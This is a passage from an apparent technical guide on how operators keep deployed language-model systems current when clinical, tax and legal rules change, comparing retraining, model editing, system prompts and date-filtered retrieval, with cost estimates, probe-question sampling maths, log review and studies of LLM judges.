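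AlphaEdit did less damage, but an operator who checked only general skills would have missed most of it. After 100 edits, Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score had fallen only from 77.9% to 76.5%, but its accuracy on medical questions from a broad exam had fallen by 9.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the medical questions fell by 28.3 points.

A hundred edits is not many for expert rules. Zeng and colleagues found between five and six revisions in each new version of a clinical guideline, so about 18 updated guidelines would require a hundred edits even if each revision needed only one.

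Editing a model is harder when there are thousands of updates. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. They conclude that editing methods work poorly at this scale. Retrieval or repeated fine-tuning combined with merging, which blends the weights of several versions of a model, could work better than editing.

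Some newer results are more encouraging. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning selected parts of three models added the facts from 930 medical edits while preserving the models' general abilities. But the medical benchmark had no reworded questions, so the result doesn't show whether the models could apply those facts to a patient. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models learned new facts through stories and questions that required several steps of reasoning. Performance stayed stable over five successive batches of updates, which might cover a year or so of changes to one guideline. But the test used general facts, not expert rules.

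These results may differ partly because Huang and colleagues trained on all 2,530 questions together, while Chen and colleagues applied their updates one by one. To avoid building one update on top of another, an operator could keep every training example and, after each set of revisions, train a fresh copy of the original model on all the examples that reflect current rules. This requires more training each time.

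### What an operator can retrain, and how often

An operator with an open model can use any of these methods. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, so the operator can't use AlphaEdit or run its own continued pretraining, but it can use a fine-tuning service if the developer offers one for that model. Wu and colleagues reported that in 2024 OpenAI let customers set the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights), the number of examples per step and the number of passes through the data. Google also let them choose the size of the trained addition. Neither company explained its method in detail, which makes a failed update hard to diagnose.

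The alternative is to wait for the developer's next model. Thede and colleagues chose a period of about five months for their benchmark because it was a typical gap between major versions. More recently, the knowledge cutoffs in Anthropic's system prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 were about four months apart. New models come too slowly for some rules. Huang and colleagues report that the NCCN guideline for the most common type of lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year. The evidence on training cutoffs also suggests that even a newer model may not have learned a recent revision.

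The operator's own training also doesn't carry over to a new model. A LoRA adapter is made for a specific model, so the operator has to train again on the new model or check whether that model already gives the current rule.

Either way, the operator has to test the new version before using it. The tests should include direct questions about each revised rule and cases that apply it without naming it. For rules that depend on dates, they should also include cases from before the change. Questions about related rules that stayed the same can show whether the revision wrongly changed those answers too, and a broader set of ordinary requests can reveal the sort of damage that RECIPE and AlphaEdit caused. Running the same tests on the previous version shows which errors are new.

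### When a rule is reversed

Rules sometimes change back, or a court blocks them. Suppose a children's clinic had fine-tuned its model on the shorter US vaccine schedule in January 2026. When a judge blocked that schedule in March, the clinic would have had to return to a saved copy of the model or remove the LoRA adapter, whereas a clinic that had put the schedule in its system prompt could have restored the earlier text within minutes. If the first clinic had trained on other revisions at the same time, it would have lost those too and had to repeat the training without the vaccine schedule. Storing each training example with the number of its change record would make it easier to find the examples to leave out.

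In about 50 SEER-Bench cases, or 2.5% of the benchmark, going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer. Extended matching raised the number of correct answers in these cases from about 28 to 31, too small a gain to support any conclusion. The cases also don't show what happens when someone trains a model on a rule and then withdraws the rule.

The clinic might try to override the training with a new instruction, but thorough training can make that harder. Slocum and colleagues told their trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, which only slightly reduced how often it repeated the false fact. Their instruction didn't state the correct fact, so one that does might work better. The clinic would still have to test it on patient cases as well as direct questions.

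## Choosing a route for each change

An operator can choose a different route for each revision. The best route depends on how soon the model must apply the new rule, how often the rule will change again and how many conversations involve it. The times and capacities in this table are rough estimates.

| | Retrieval from a versioned store | System prompt | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Minutes to hours after someone approves the entry | The next conversation | Days to months, including tests |
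| Undoing it | Correct the entry or its dates | Restore the earlier text | Return to an earlier copy, which may also lose other revisions |
| Showing the source | Software can print the source and version | Only if the prompt includes them | The model can only cite from memory |
| Number of rules | Thousands | Probably a few dozen at most | Thousands of examples, which the model may apply unevenly |
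| Running cost | A search and some passages for each question that needs them | Every conversation carries every rule | Almost nothing per question, but new training for each revision and each new model |
| Typical failure | The search misses the rule or returns the wrong version | The model drops a condition, or nobody removes an old instruction | The model recites the new rule but applies the old one to a case |

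Retrieval failures are also the easiest to diagnose, because the operator can check the search log to see which passages the model received. After a failed training run, the operator can only look for the problem by asking the model more questions.

### A direct test of retrieval and training

Few studies compare these routes on the same rules. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* uses a benchmark called DriftMedQA to compare retrieval and training, but not the system prompt. The researchers took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each one, they wrote a contradictory version to serve as the outdated advice, for example by changing an age limit from under 60 to under 70 or replacing one drug with another.

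Qwen2.5-72B then turned each of the 390 recommendations into 11 patient scenarios. One was neutral, and the other ten each added a complication such as the patient's own diagnosis or financial situation. This gave 4,290 scenarios, half with current advice and half with outdated advice. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario. The study uses three main scores:

- **Endorsing current advice:** the share of the 2,145 scenarios with current advice in which the model endorsed it.
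- **Rejecting outdated advice:** the share of the 2,145 scenarios with outdated advice in which the model rejected it.
- **Conflict ratio:** a measure of how often the model accepts both versions. Each current scenario has an outdated counterpart. Among the pairs in which the model endorsed at least one version, this is the share in which it endorsed both.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice, so it endorsed the other 60.5%. Since the two endorsement rates add up to 150.5%, it must have accepted both versions in at least half of the pairs. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed more of both, accepting 92% of the current advice and rejecting only 27.8% of the outdated advice.

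Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice and had the lowest conflict ratio, 0.34. But it was not among the top three models on the average of the first two scores, and the third-best averaged 0.60, so it can have endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. It avoided contradictions partly by rejecting most advice. A low conflict ratio is reassuring only if the model also accepts correct advice.

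### Adding retrieval made two models worse

For the retrieval test, the researchers built a store of the 195 current recommendations and gave the two best matches for every scenario to six of the seven models, all except Qwen2.5-72B. They tested preference training on only three small models, because they lacked the computing power and access to train the others. The table shows the conflict ratios the paper gives for two of those three.

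| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Preference training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | Below 0.34 | 0.10 |

Retrieval lowered the conflict ratio for most models but raised it for these two, even though the store contained no outdated advice and the search found the right recommendation 92% of the time. The researchers suggest that retrieval can make a model more likely to affirm flawed advice when the detail that rules it out is subtle. For example, if a scenario proposes a treatment for adults under 70 and the retrieved text recommends it for adults under 60, a small model may approve the proposal because the treatment matches, despite the different age limit.

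For preference training, the researchers used a common method called direct preference optimization. Each training example has a question, a preferred answer that endorses the current recommendation, and a rejected answer that endorses the outdated one. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(current) / *p*₀(current)) − log(*p*(outdated) / *p*₀(outdated))])

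Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, *p*₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, *β* is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the current answer and halves that of the outdated one, σ rises to 0.8 with *β* set to 1, and the loss falls. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which only makes the desired answer more likely, this method also trains the model against the outdated one.

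The researchers continued until each model chose the current version in all 195 pairs. Yet Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio in the patient scenarios fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. The model had memorised all the rules but could barely apply them to patients, much like the models in Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

Combining the two methods worked much better and gave all three trained models their highest average scores. The researchers suggest the training helped the models use the retrieved text. But Llama-3-8B still accepted both versions in about a quarter of the pairs where it accepted at least one.

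### What DriftMedQA supports

The biggest weakness is that the researchers invented the outdated advice, so a model that endorsed it was not repeating an old rule from its training data. It had probably missed a wrong detail or gone along with the plan in the scenario. A real superseded rule may appear in thousands of articles, and training a model to reject it could be harder than training it to reject invented advice.

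The training also covered the same 195 pairs as the test. That is reasonable for an operator who wants to teach a fixed set of rules, but it doesn't show how the model would handle the next revision. The study didn't check whether the training damaged other medical knowledge, though such damage was a serious problem for the editing methods tested on SEER-Bench. The retrieval store was unusually easy to search because it held only the 195 correct answers.

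All seven models in the study date from 2024, and the trained ones have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect from these results that a large current model would need preference training. The results are still a good reason to test any system with users who propose the old rule, because the model may not disagree with them even when the prompt contains a correct passage.

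### Learning new facts without an old answer to replace

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result for training. They tested three older models with about 7 billion parameters on questions about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each question required several facts and had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

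| Model | No update (%) | Continued pretraining (%) | Retrieval (%) | Fine-tuning on questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Training on the articles alone barely helped, so training a model only on the text of a new guideline is unlikely to help much. Fine-tuning on questions did better than retrieval, but part of that gain probably came from practice with the question format. The fine-tuned models had an extra component trained to pick an answer, and fine-tuning produced a similar improvement on an older set of school science questions, where the facts were not new.

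Learning about new events, such as who won an election in 2024, also doesn't require a model to override an earlier answer. Learning a new treatment threshold does, because the model has already learned the old one. For revised rules, these results are therefore best read as an upper limit on what fine-tuning a small model can achieve.

### What a rule costs to carry

A rule in the system prompt uses tokens in every conversation, even when it isn't needed. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, with one question in each. Adding a 400-token rule to the prompt means processing 400 million more tokens a day. If only 500 of those conversations concern the rule, retrieving 2,000 tokens for each of them adds one million.

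Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens in late 2026. At that price, the prompt would cost $1,600 a day and the retrieved passages $4.

Prompt caching narrows the cost gap. A provider can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Reusing cached text on Claude Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the normal price, so the 400 million tokens would cost about $80 a day. Retrieved passages vary with the question, so they rarely benefit.

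The $4 figure also assumes that the system searches only when it needs to. If it added 2,000 tokens to every conversation, it would process two billion tokens a day, at a cost of $8,000. One solution is to give the model a search tool and let it decide when to search, but Anthropic adds 286 tokens to each Claude Opus 5.5 request that offers a tool, not counting the tool's own description. With caching, those 286 tokens would cost about $57 a day, so for a single rule the two routes cost almost the same.

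The difference grows with the number of rules. Fifty rules of 400 tokens each would add 20 billion prompt tokens a day, costing about $4,000 even at the cached price, while the same search tool could serve all fifty. An operator can also avoid the tool's overhead by having its own software decide when to search.

Caching depends on a few conditions:

- **Length:** OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gave minimums of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. A 400-token prompt is too short for any of these, so the rule has to be part of a longer one.
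- **Traffic:** Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes by default and restarts the clock with each use. A service with a million conversations a day would keep the cache active. A clinic that gets one question an hour would pay to save the text each time, at 1.25 times the normal price, and never reuse it.
- **Order:** a change anywhere in the prompt prevents reuse of everything after it. The operator should put stable rules first, and the current time or the user's details later.

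Editing a rule therefore makes the provider process the prompt again. Saving a 5,000-token prompt to the cache on Claude Opus 5.5 costs only two and a half cents, so protecting the cache is no reason to delay a correction. Caching also doesn't help the model follow a long list of rules, and its difficulty doing so is often a stronger reason than price to keep rules out of the prompt.

### An urgent withdrawal

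Suppose a hospital learns that a cancer drug has lost its approval, as happened with sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer. The system prompt is the best first route because it takes effect at the next conversation and doesn't depend on a search. That matters here, since a doctor may ask what to give after platinum chemotherapy and a checkpoint inhibitor without naming the drug. The hospital could add:

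> Since 22 November 2024, sacituzumab govitecan (Trodelvy) has had no FDA approval for urothelial cancer. Do not recommend it for this cancer, and say so if the user proposes it. It is still approved for breast cancer.

Some doctors may already have a conversation open. Anthropic lets operators of Claude Opus 4.8 add a system instruction partway through a conversation without losing the cached text before it, so the hospital's software could add the correction to those conversations too.

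The hospital should also add the withdrawal to its versioned store and give the old recommendation an end date. It can then test three cases: a doctor who asks for the next treatment, a doctor who proposes the withdrawn drug, and a patient with breast cancer. Once the system passes all three without the prompt text, the hospital can consider removing that text.

Retraining is too slow for the first response. The withdrawal came only weeks after the manufacturer announced it, so a hospital that acted on the announcement would soon have had to change its wording, which takes minutes in a prompt.

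### A threshold that changes every year

The US cap on the deduction for state and local taxes will keep changing through 2030. A tax service should keep each year's figure in a versioned store and filter lookups by tax year. The system prompt needs only a general instruction to look up annual figures and never give them from memory.

With this approach, the operator can enter next year's cap as soon as it is official, with a start date of 1 January, and the filter will switch to it on that date. If the figure is in the prompt instead, the operator has to edit the text on the right day or write out several years' figures. A short dated table in the prompt would work for a service that needs only two or three thresholds, but a general tax service may need hundreds.

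Retraining suits this case worst. The service needs several years' figures at once because people file late and amend old returns, and fine-tuned models have attached new facts to the wrong dates. Even with yearly retraining, each model would be out of date twelve months later.

If an answer requires a calculation, ordinary software should do it with the figure from the store. The model then only has to identify the tax year and explain the result.

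### A guideline replaced as a whole

When a new edition rewrites most of a guideline, the operator should load it into the store as a complete set and switch every entry on the same day. During a gradual switch, the system could combine two editions in one answer. For example, if the store held the new lung cancer stages alongside treatment advice written for the old ones, the system could stage a patient correctly and then look up treatment meant for a different group of patients.

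The lymphoma guideline that May studied had 30 substantive changes, too many to put in the prompt alongside everything else. The operator could include only the few changes where an outdated answer would be dangerous, plus a rule about patients who began treatment under the earlier edition.

Retraining is worth considering here if the hospital runs a small model on its own computers and the new edition changes concepts that affect many answers, as cancer staging does. The results from SEER-Bench and DriftMedQA suggest that the hospital should train the model on patient cases and keep retrieval in place, so the model still receives the exact text. The hospital should first test the model with retrieval alone, because it may not need training.

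An operator with limited time should also prioritize the latest revisions. Ahmed and colleagues asked twelve models about medical reversals without supplying documents. All twelve did very well on changes made years before training, but on recent changes accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this drop may be because the recent questions were harder.

### Whether date-filtered retrieval is enough

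Researchers disagree about how far retrieval can solve the problem. Prior and colleagues conclude from their German tests that a legal system must treat the dates of a law as a "hard constraint". Cymbler and colleagues similarly argue that the solution is to index every version and search by date, "not bigger models". They list four errors that a legal search can make:

- It returns current law for a question about the past.
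- It returns a law that has passed but has not yet taken effect.
- It picks the wrong version when someone asks for an article as it stood before a particular amendment.
- It returns one version when the question compares two.

A date filter prevents the first two errors if the store and the governing date are correct. Preventing the third also requires a record of which law made each change, and preventing the fourth requires a search that keeps both versions. Cymbler and colleagues consistently observed only the first error, because their questions did not test the others.

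Models can also make mistakes when they have the right text. Retrieval made two models in DriftMedQA more likely to contradict themselves, and the strongest model in ChronoEvo left out or misstated part of the new guidance in more than a fifth of its answers. Because the models in both studies already had the current text, which is all a date filter can provide, these results don't show that filtering is unnecessary.

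Ahmed and colleagues found that models nearly always gave the current answer when given a current document, which seems to contradict DriftMedQA. The difference may arise because their models had to answer a question, while those in DriftMedQA had to judge a plan somebody else proposed. Doctors may use a system for either task, so one that answers open questions correctly can still approve an outdated prescription.

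Prompting and training have not replaced the date filter, which means the model doesn't have to choose the version of the law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that a short reminder about dates helped with cases under old Chinese law mainly when models reasoned before answering. With the reminder, GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 with medium reasoning and 0.09 with none. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system that trains small added components as the law changes and selects among them for each question. It avoids overwriting what the model learned about old law, but it can't learn a new law until text about it reaches the training data.

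For rules with several versions in use, the evidence therefore supports starting with a date filter. If the system still leaves out conditions, the operator can rewrite the store's entry as a short, complete rule and place it above the original passage. Trying this takes far fewer resources than training, and the operator can undo it as easily as any other change to the store.

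## Detecting superseded rules in a deployed system

After delivering a new rule, an operator still has to check that the system uses it. Ordinary monitoring is poor at this because operators typically track response times, error messages, refusals, user ratings and changes in what people ask about, and a revision may not affect any of these. For example, the correct answer to whether a German tenant could object to a notice of termination by email changed in January 2025, but tenants would have typed much the same question in December 2024. If the system kept telling them to sign by hand, its answers would look as fluent and consistent as before.

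Most users ask because they don't know the rule, so they rarely report the error. A tenant told to post a signed letter may never learn that an email would have been enough. Professionals can miss outdated rules too. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for developers, describes automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt, and the risk rises when there is little time to consider other information.

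The operator therefore has to look for the old rule by testing the system with prepared questions and reading real conversations on the affected topics.

### Writing the questions

A probe question is a test question whose answer differs between the old and the new version of a rule. The change record holds both versions and the effective date, so an operator can write the probes as soon as an expert approves the record. As when testing a retrained model, the operator needs direct questions about each revision, cases that apply the rule, and control questions whose answers the revision did not change.

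A set for the tenancy rule might look like this:

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Does an objection I send today need a handwritten signature? | No, an email is enough | The system states the old rule |
| I objected by email on 20 February 2025. Is the form valid? | Yes | The system can't apply the new rule to a case |
| My landlord says my unsigned email from March 2025 doesn't count. Is that right? | No | The system accepts the old rule when a user proposes it |
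| I objected by email on 20 December 2024. Is the form valid? | No | The system applies the new rule to earlier events |
| Can my landlord end the lease by email? | No, the notice still needs a handwritten signature | The system has extended the revision to another document |
| I objected by email around New Year 2025. Is the form valid? | The system should ask for the date | The system guesses which version applies |

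The question about the landlord's claim is there because models in the DriftMedQA test often endorsed outdated advice that a scenario put to them.

The operator should sort the answers into three groups: those that match the current rule, those that match the old one, and those that match neither. Only the second group is evidence that the model is still following the old rule. Answers in the third group need a different fix.

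Ordinary software can grade a yes-or-no answer or a dose. Grading a longer answer requires a list of the conditions that a complete answer must contain. If a model assigns the grades, a person should still check some of them. In ChronoEvo, the automatic grader disagreed with physicians about full incorporation in roughly one case in seven.

It also helps to keep some test questions hidden from the people who edit the system prompt. Otherwise they may adjust the prompt until the system answers those questions correctly, and nobody will know how it handles others.

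### How many questions to ask

Suppose that the old rule appears in a share *p* of the relevant answers. The chance that *n* independent questions reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the old rule appears in 5% of answers, 59 questions give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Rarer failures need many more questions:

| Share of relevant answers with the old rule (%) | Questions for a 95% chance of seeing it |
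|---|---|
| 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 2 | 149 |
| 1 | 299 |

If a system gives no outdated answers to 59 questions, its failure rate could still be nearly 5%. For a service with 500 relevant conversations a day, that could mean about 25 outdated answers daily. For a withdrawn cancer drug, an operator would probably want the 299 questions, which cost little to run once written.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Rewording one question 59 times violates that assumption, because the versions may all retrieve the same passage and succeed or fail together. The operator should vary the patient or taxpayer, the date, the level of detail and whether the user names the rule.

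How the questions are spread across rules also matters. A service might handle 19 of its 20 revised rules perfectly and always get the last one wrong. If each rule comes up equally often, the average failure rate is 5%, so 59 questions drawn at random would have a 95% chance of finding the bad rule. Asking three questions about each rule, 60 in total, would be certain to find it. But if the system got that rule wrong only half the time, three questions would miss the problem in one case out of eight. Rules that could lead to injury if the system gets them wrong therefore need larger sets of questions.

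### Running the questions through the whole system

Test questions should go through the same interface users see, with the live system prompt, document store, search, date filter and output checks in place. A test of the model alone could miss an old instruction in the prompt or saved answers, which some services reuse for common questions.

The operator should run the probes before the update, when the system ought to fail them. If the system already gives the new answer, the probe can't show that the update worked, and the operator may not need the update. If a rule has not yet taken effect, the old answer is still correct for today's cases, so the operator has to run the probes again on the effective date.

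After that, operators have reason to repeat the questions whenever the model, the system prompt or the store changes. A new model may have learned a different version of the rule, and a rewritten prompt may drop a condition. Rebuilding the search index can change which passages the model receives even if nobody has edited a rule. Repeating the questions on a regular schedule is also useful, because some changes happen without the operator's involvement. A developer may update a model without changing its name, or a court may block a rule that was in force the week before.

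The operator should ask some of the questions late in a long conversation, when models tend to follow instructions less reliably. The operator should also repeat each question several times, because the model's answer may vary. If the service covers several countries or has separate products for doctors and patients, each country or product needs its own run of the questions.

A team can check whether the system still needs a correction by removing it from a test copy of the prompt and running the same questions, perhaps after moving to a newer model.

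### Finding the relevant conversations

Prepared questions reflect what the operator expects people to ask. Real conversations can reveal other failures, such as those that occur when a doctor describes a patient without naming the drug or a taxpayer mixes two tax years in one message. But reading randomly chosen logs is a very slow way to find these failures.

Suppose one conversation in 2,000 concerns a revised rule and 5% of the answers in those conversations follow the old version. A random sample of 10,000 logs would contain an average of five relevant conversations and 0.25 failures, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 22%. Reviewers would have to read roughly 120,000 random logs to raise that chance to 95%.

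Searching by topic first means a reviewer has to read far fewer conversations. In a service with a million conversations a day, one in 2,000 is 500 relevant conversations, and reading 59 of them would give the same 95% chance. If a keyword search returns 2,000 conversations, including all 500, a reviewer who reads about 240 of them at random can expect to find 60 relevant ones.

The search should cover the answers as well as the questions. A doctor may never type "sacituzumab govitecan", but an outdated answer would probably contain the name. Searching answers for an old drug, dose or threshold is an easy way to find ones that may be outdated. Some matches will be false alarms, because a good answer may mention the drug to say that it has lost its approval.

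This search still misses outdated answers that leave something out, such as a blood test that a new guideline adds. To catch these, the operator needs to read a sample of conversations on the topic that contain no suspicious words. The operator also needs to read a small random sample of all traffic to see what the topic search misses.

These logs contain medical and financial details, so before the review starts, the operator has to decide who may read them and remove names where possible.

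### Tracing a failure to its source

Suppose a test or a log shows the system following an old rule, for example by recommending sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer. The operator can usually narrow down the cause by checking the search log and the full prompt and rerunning the query a few times.

| What the operator finds | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The service reused a saved answer without calling the model | Stored answers from before the revision | Delete saved answers on the topic |
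| The search returned the 2024 recommendation | A missing end date, or a copy of the document outside the versioned store | Correct the dates or exclude the copy |
| The search returned nothing on the withdrawal | No entry for the removal, or a search that failed to match it | Add the entry or improve the search |
| The prompt contains the old advice | An instruction that nobody removed | Replace it |
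| The user supplied the old advice earlier in the conversation | The model went along with the user | Add an explicit instruction to correct that advice |
| The model received only the current rule but gave the old one | Probably knowledge in the weights | State the rule more clearly in the prompt, then consider another model or training |

The last row needs care because the model may have misread the current rule rather than recalled the old one. The operator can ask the same question with no documents or special instructions. If the model still gives the old advice, its weights are a plausible source. If it gives the current advice, something in the live system is probably causing the error. Changing one part of the system at a time, and testing each change several times, separates these explanations better than asking the model why it gave its answer.

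More than one source may be causing the failure, so the operator should rerun the whole test set, including the control questions, after each repair. The operator should also add the conversation that revealed the failure to the set.

### When the answer key is out of date

A test can itself contain superseded rules, as happened with MedGUIDE, the 2025 set of multiple-choice questions on US cancer guidelines. Huang and colleagues used its lung and liver cancer questions to test Qwen3-4B before and after they trained it on current guidelines with extended matching questions. They also had experts compare MedGUIDE's questions with the latest guidelines, and 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still matched, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions did.

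| Questions | Answer key | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, SEER-Bench | Current | 44.8 | 58.4 |
| Lung cancer, MedGUIDE | Largely outdated | 32.7 | 23.2 |
| Liver cancer, SEER-Bench | Current | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| Liver cancer, MedGUIDE | Mostly current | 63.1 | 82.1 |

The trained model scored higher on every set except the one with the outdated key, where it scored lower. The seven other updating methods the researchers tried, including retrieval and editing, also lowered the score on that set. An operator that automatically blocks any model scoring lower than its predecessor would have rejected all these updates and kept the older model.

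Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the old answer key, which is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. If the key is still right for 43.8% of the questions, a model that always followed current guidelines should score around 44%. The trained model scored 23.2%, so it must have missed at least 47% of those questions. The two lung cancer results also measure somewhat different skills, because SEER-Bench tests cancer staging and MedGUIDE tests clinical decisions.

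The scores of larger models are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 matched MedGUIDE's lung cancer key on 82.1% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85.1%. Even if GPT-5.4 got every still-valid question right, it must have chosen the keyed answer on about two thirds of the others. It may have followed old rules, or the wording of the questions may have pointed towards the old answers. Some questions may also differ from the current guideline only in details that don't change the best option. We can't tell these explanations apart from the score alone, and a reader who didn't know the key was old would take 82.1% as a good result.

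An operator can avoid this confusion by giving each test question a validity interval and the number of its change record. When a rule changes, the expert who approves the new record can also approve the new answer. The old answer is worth keeping so that the operator can mark each response against both versions. After a successful update, the model should give the old answer less often and the new one more often. If it gives both less often, it has lost the old rule without learning the current one.

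### Using a model to check answers

Some operators will want a second model to flag outdated rules, because it can read far more answers than a person can. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* showed that gaps in a change record can mislead such model judges. It also measured how well they work with a correct record or with none.

The researchers drew 48 replacements at random from the simpler cases in the Internet Engineering Task Force's index of technical standards and built four kinds of answer:

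- **Outdated:** cites the old document for a date after its replacement.
- **Current:** cites the new document for the same date.
- **Historical:** cites the old document for a date before the new one existed, which is correct.
- **Amended:** cites an older document that a newer one changed without replacing, which is also correct.

The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but the researchers removed any sentence announcing the replacement from the abstracts. They counted an outdated answer as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. In one condition the judges also saw a correct entry from the record of replacements.

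| Judge | Outdated answers caught, texts only | Outdated answers caught, correct record | False alarms on amended documents, texts only | False alarms on amended documents, correct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

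With a correct record, the judges did almost exactly what a simple lookup would do, so this setup is a poor test of whether they can find an error that the record doesn't cover. With half of the entries deleted, Gemma caught none of the 24 affected answers, down from 13, and the other three judges also caught fewer.

A second random draw of deleted entries gave a similar result. Gemini's catches fell from 22 of 24 to 4, and Claude's from 19 to 12. The two draws shared half their entries, so this is only a partial repeat. In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without comment. The researchers then gave the judges a way to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 answers in the first draw, and no other judge used it more than three times.

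Judges relied partly on how similar the documents looked. When the old and new titles were almost identical, each judge caught at least 29 of 33 outdated answers from the texts alone. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. This matters for expert rules because two editions of a clinical guideline usually share a title, but an FDA withdrawal notice looks nothing like the guideline recommendation it undermines.

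An earlier pilot showed why the historical answers were essential. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated answers from the texts, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 historical answers, so it was flagging nearly every old document regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to five. In the main experiment, each of the four judges wrongly flagged at most three of the 48 historical answers.

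The reason for each flag also matters. Given only the texts, Claude, Gemini and Gemma each found fault with 19 to 22 of the 48 current answers, but never because they thought the document was outdated. The researchers suspect that the wording of the questions caused these complaints, since the questions used the old document's title while the answers cited a new one. An operator who treated every complaint as a possible outdated rule would waste a lot of reviewers' time.

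These results come from one collection of technical standards, where each new document replaces an old one entirely. A guideline revision that changes one dose would probably be harder to detect, and the judges saw only abstracts. The researchers used an AI assistant from the developer of one of the judges to draft their plan, write the software and analyse the results, although they checked its work and the correct answers came from the publisher's index. They released the software, so operators can test their own judges on their own documents. Testing a judge under the main conditions takes about 1,200 calls.

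Even a fairly good judge can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle if it runs on every conversation. Suppose it catches 90% of outdated answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On the 500 relevant conversations in the earlier example, it would flag about 22 of the 25 outdated answers and about 10 correct ones. On all million conversations, it would flag the same 22 along with roughly 20,000 false alarms. The topic search should therefore come first. Where an answer includes a document number, ordinary software can check that number against the record without a judge.

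### Asking the model for its source

A simpler check, asking the model which guideline it is following and looking up the date, works poorly when the model answers from memory. The reason is visible in results from CPGBench, the benchmark that Tan and colleagues built from 3,418 clinical guidelines.

The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. A language model wrote a conversation around each one. The tested models had to identify the recommendation and name its guideline. In a separate task, they had to continue a conversation, and another model judged whether the reply followed the recommendation.

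| Model | Identified the recommendation (%) | Named the right guideline (%) | Followed the recommendation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 | 8.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 4.2 | 37.3 |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

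Rejecting every answer that cites a wrong title would discard many answers whose content was correct. A correct title is also weak evidence that a rule is current, because successive editions often share a title. In a system with retrieval, the operator can check the passages the model received, which are far better evidence than the model's own account of its sources.

The last column supports testing with realistic cases. Llama-3-8B and GPT-5 identified almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many in conversation. An operator who tested only whether the models could identify recommendations would have rated them about equally.

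Fifty-six clinicians judged over 99% of the conversations suitable for these tests. They agreed substantially with the automatic grader, with a kappa between 0.62 and 0.84 depending on the task. The benchmark doesn't measure outdated answers directly, though. It accepts guidelines from as far back as 2015, so some of its recommendations may be outdated, and a model could lose marks for following a newer one. The tested models date from April 2024 to August 2025, and later ones may be better at naming sources.

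### What US regulators ask for

An operator's legal duties depend partly on whether the law treats its system as a medical device. In the United States, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a device. According to the FDA, it has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
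- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

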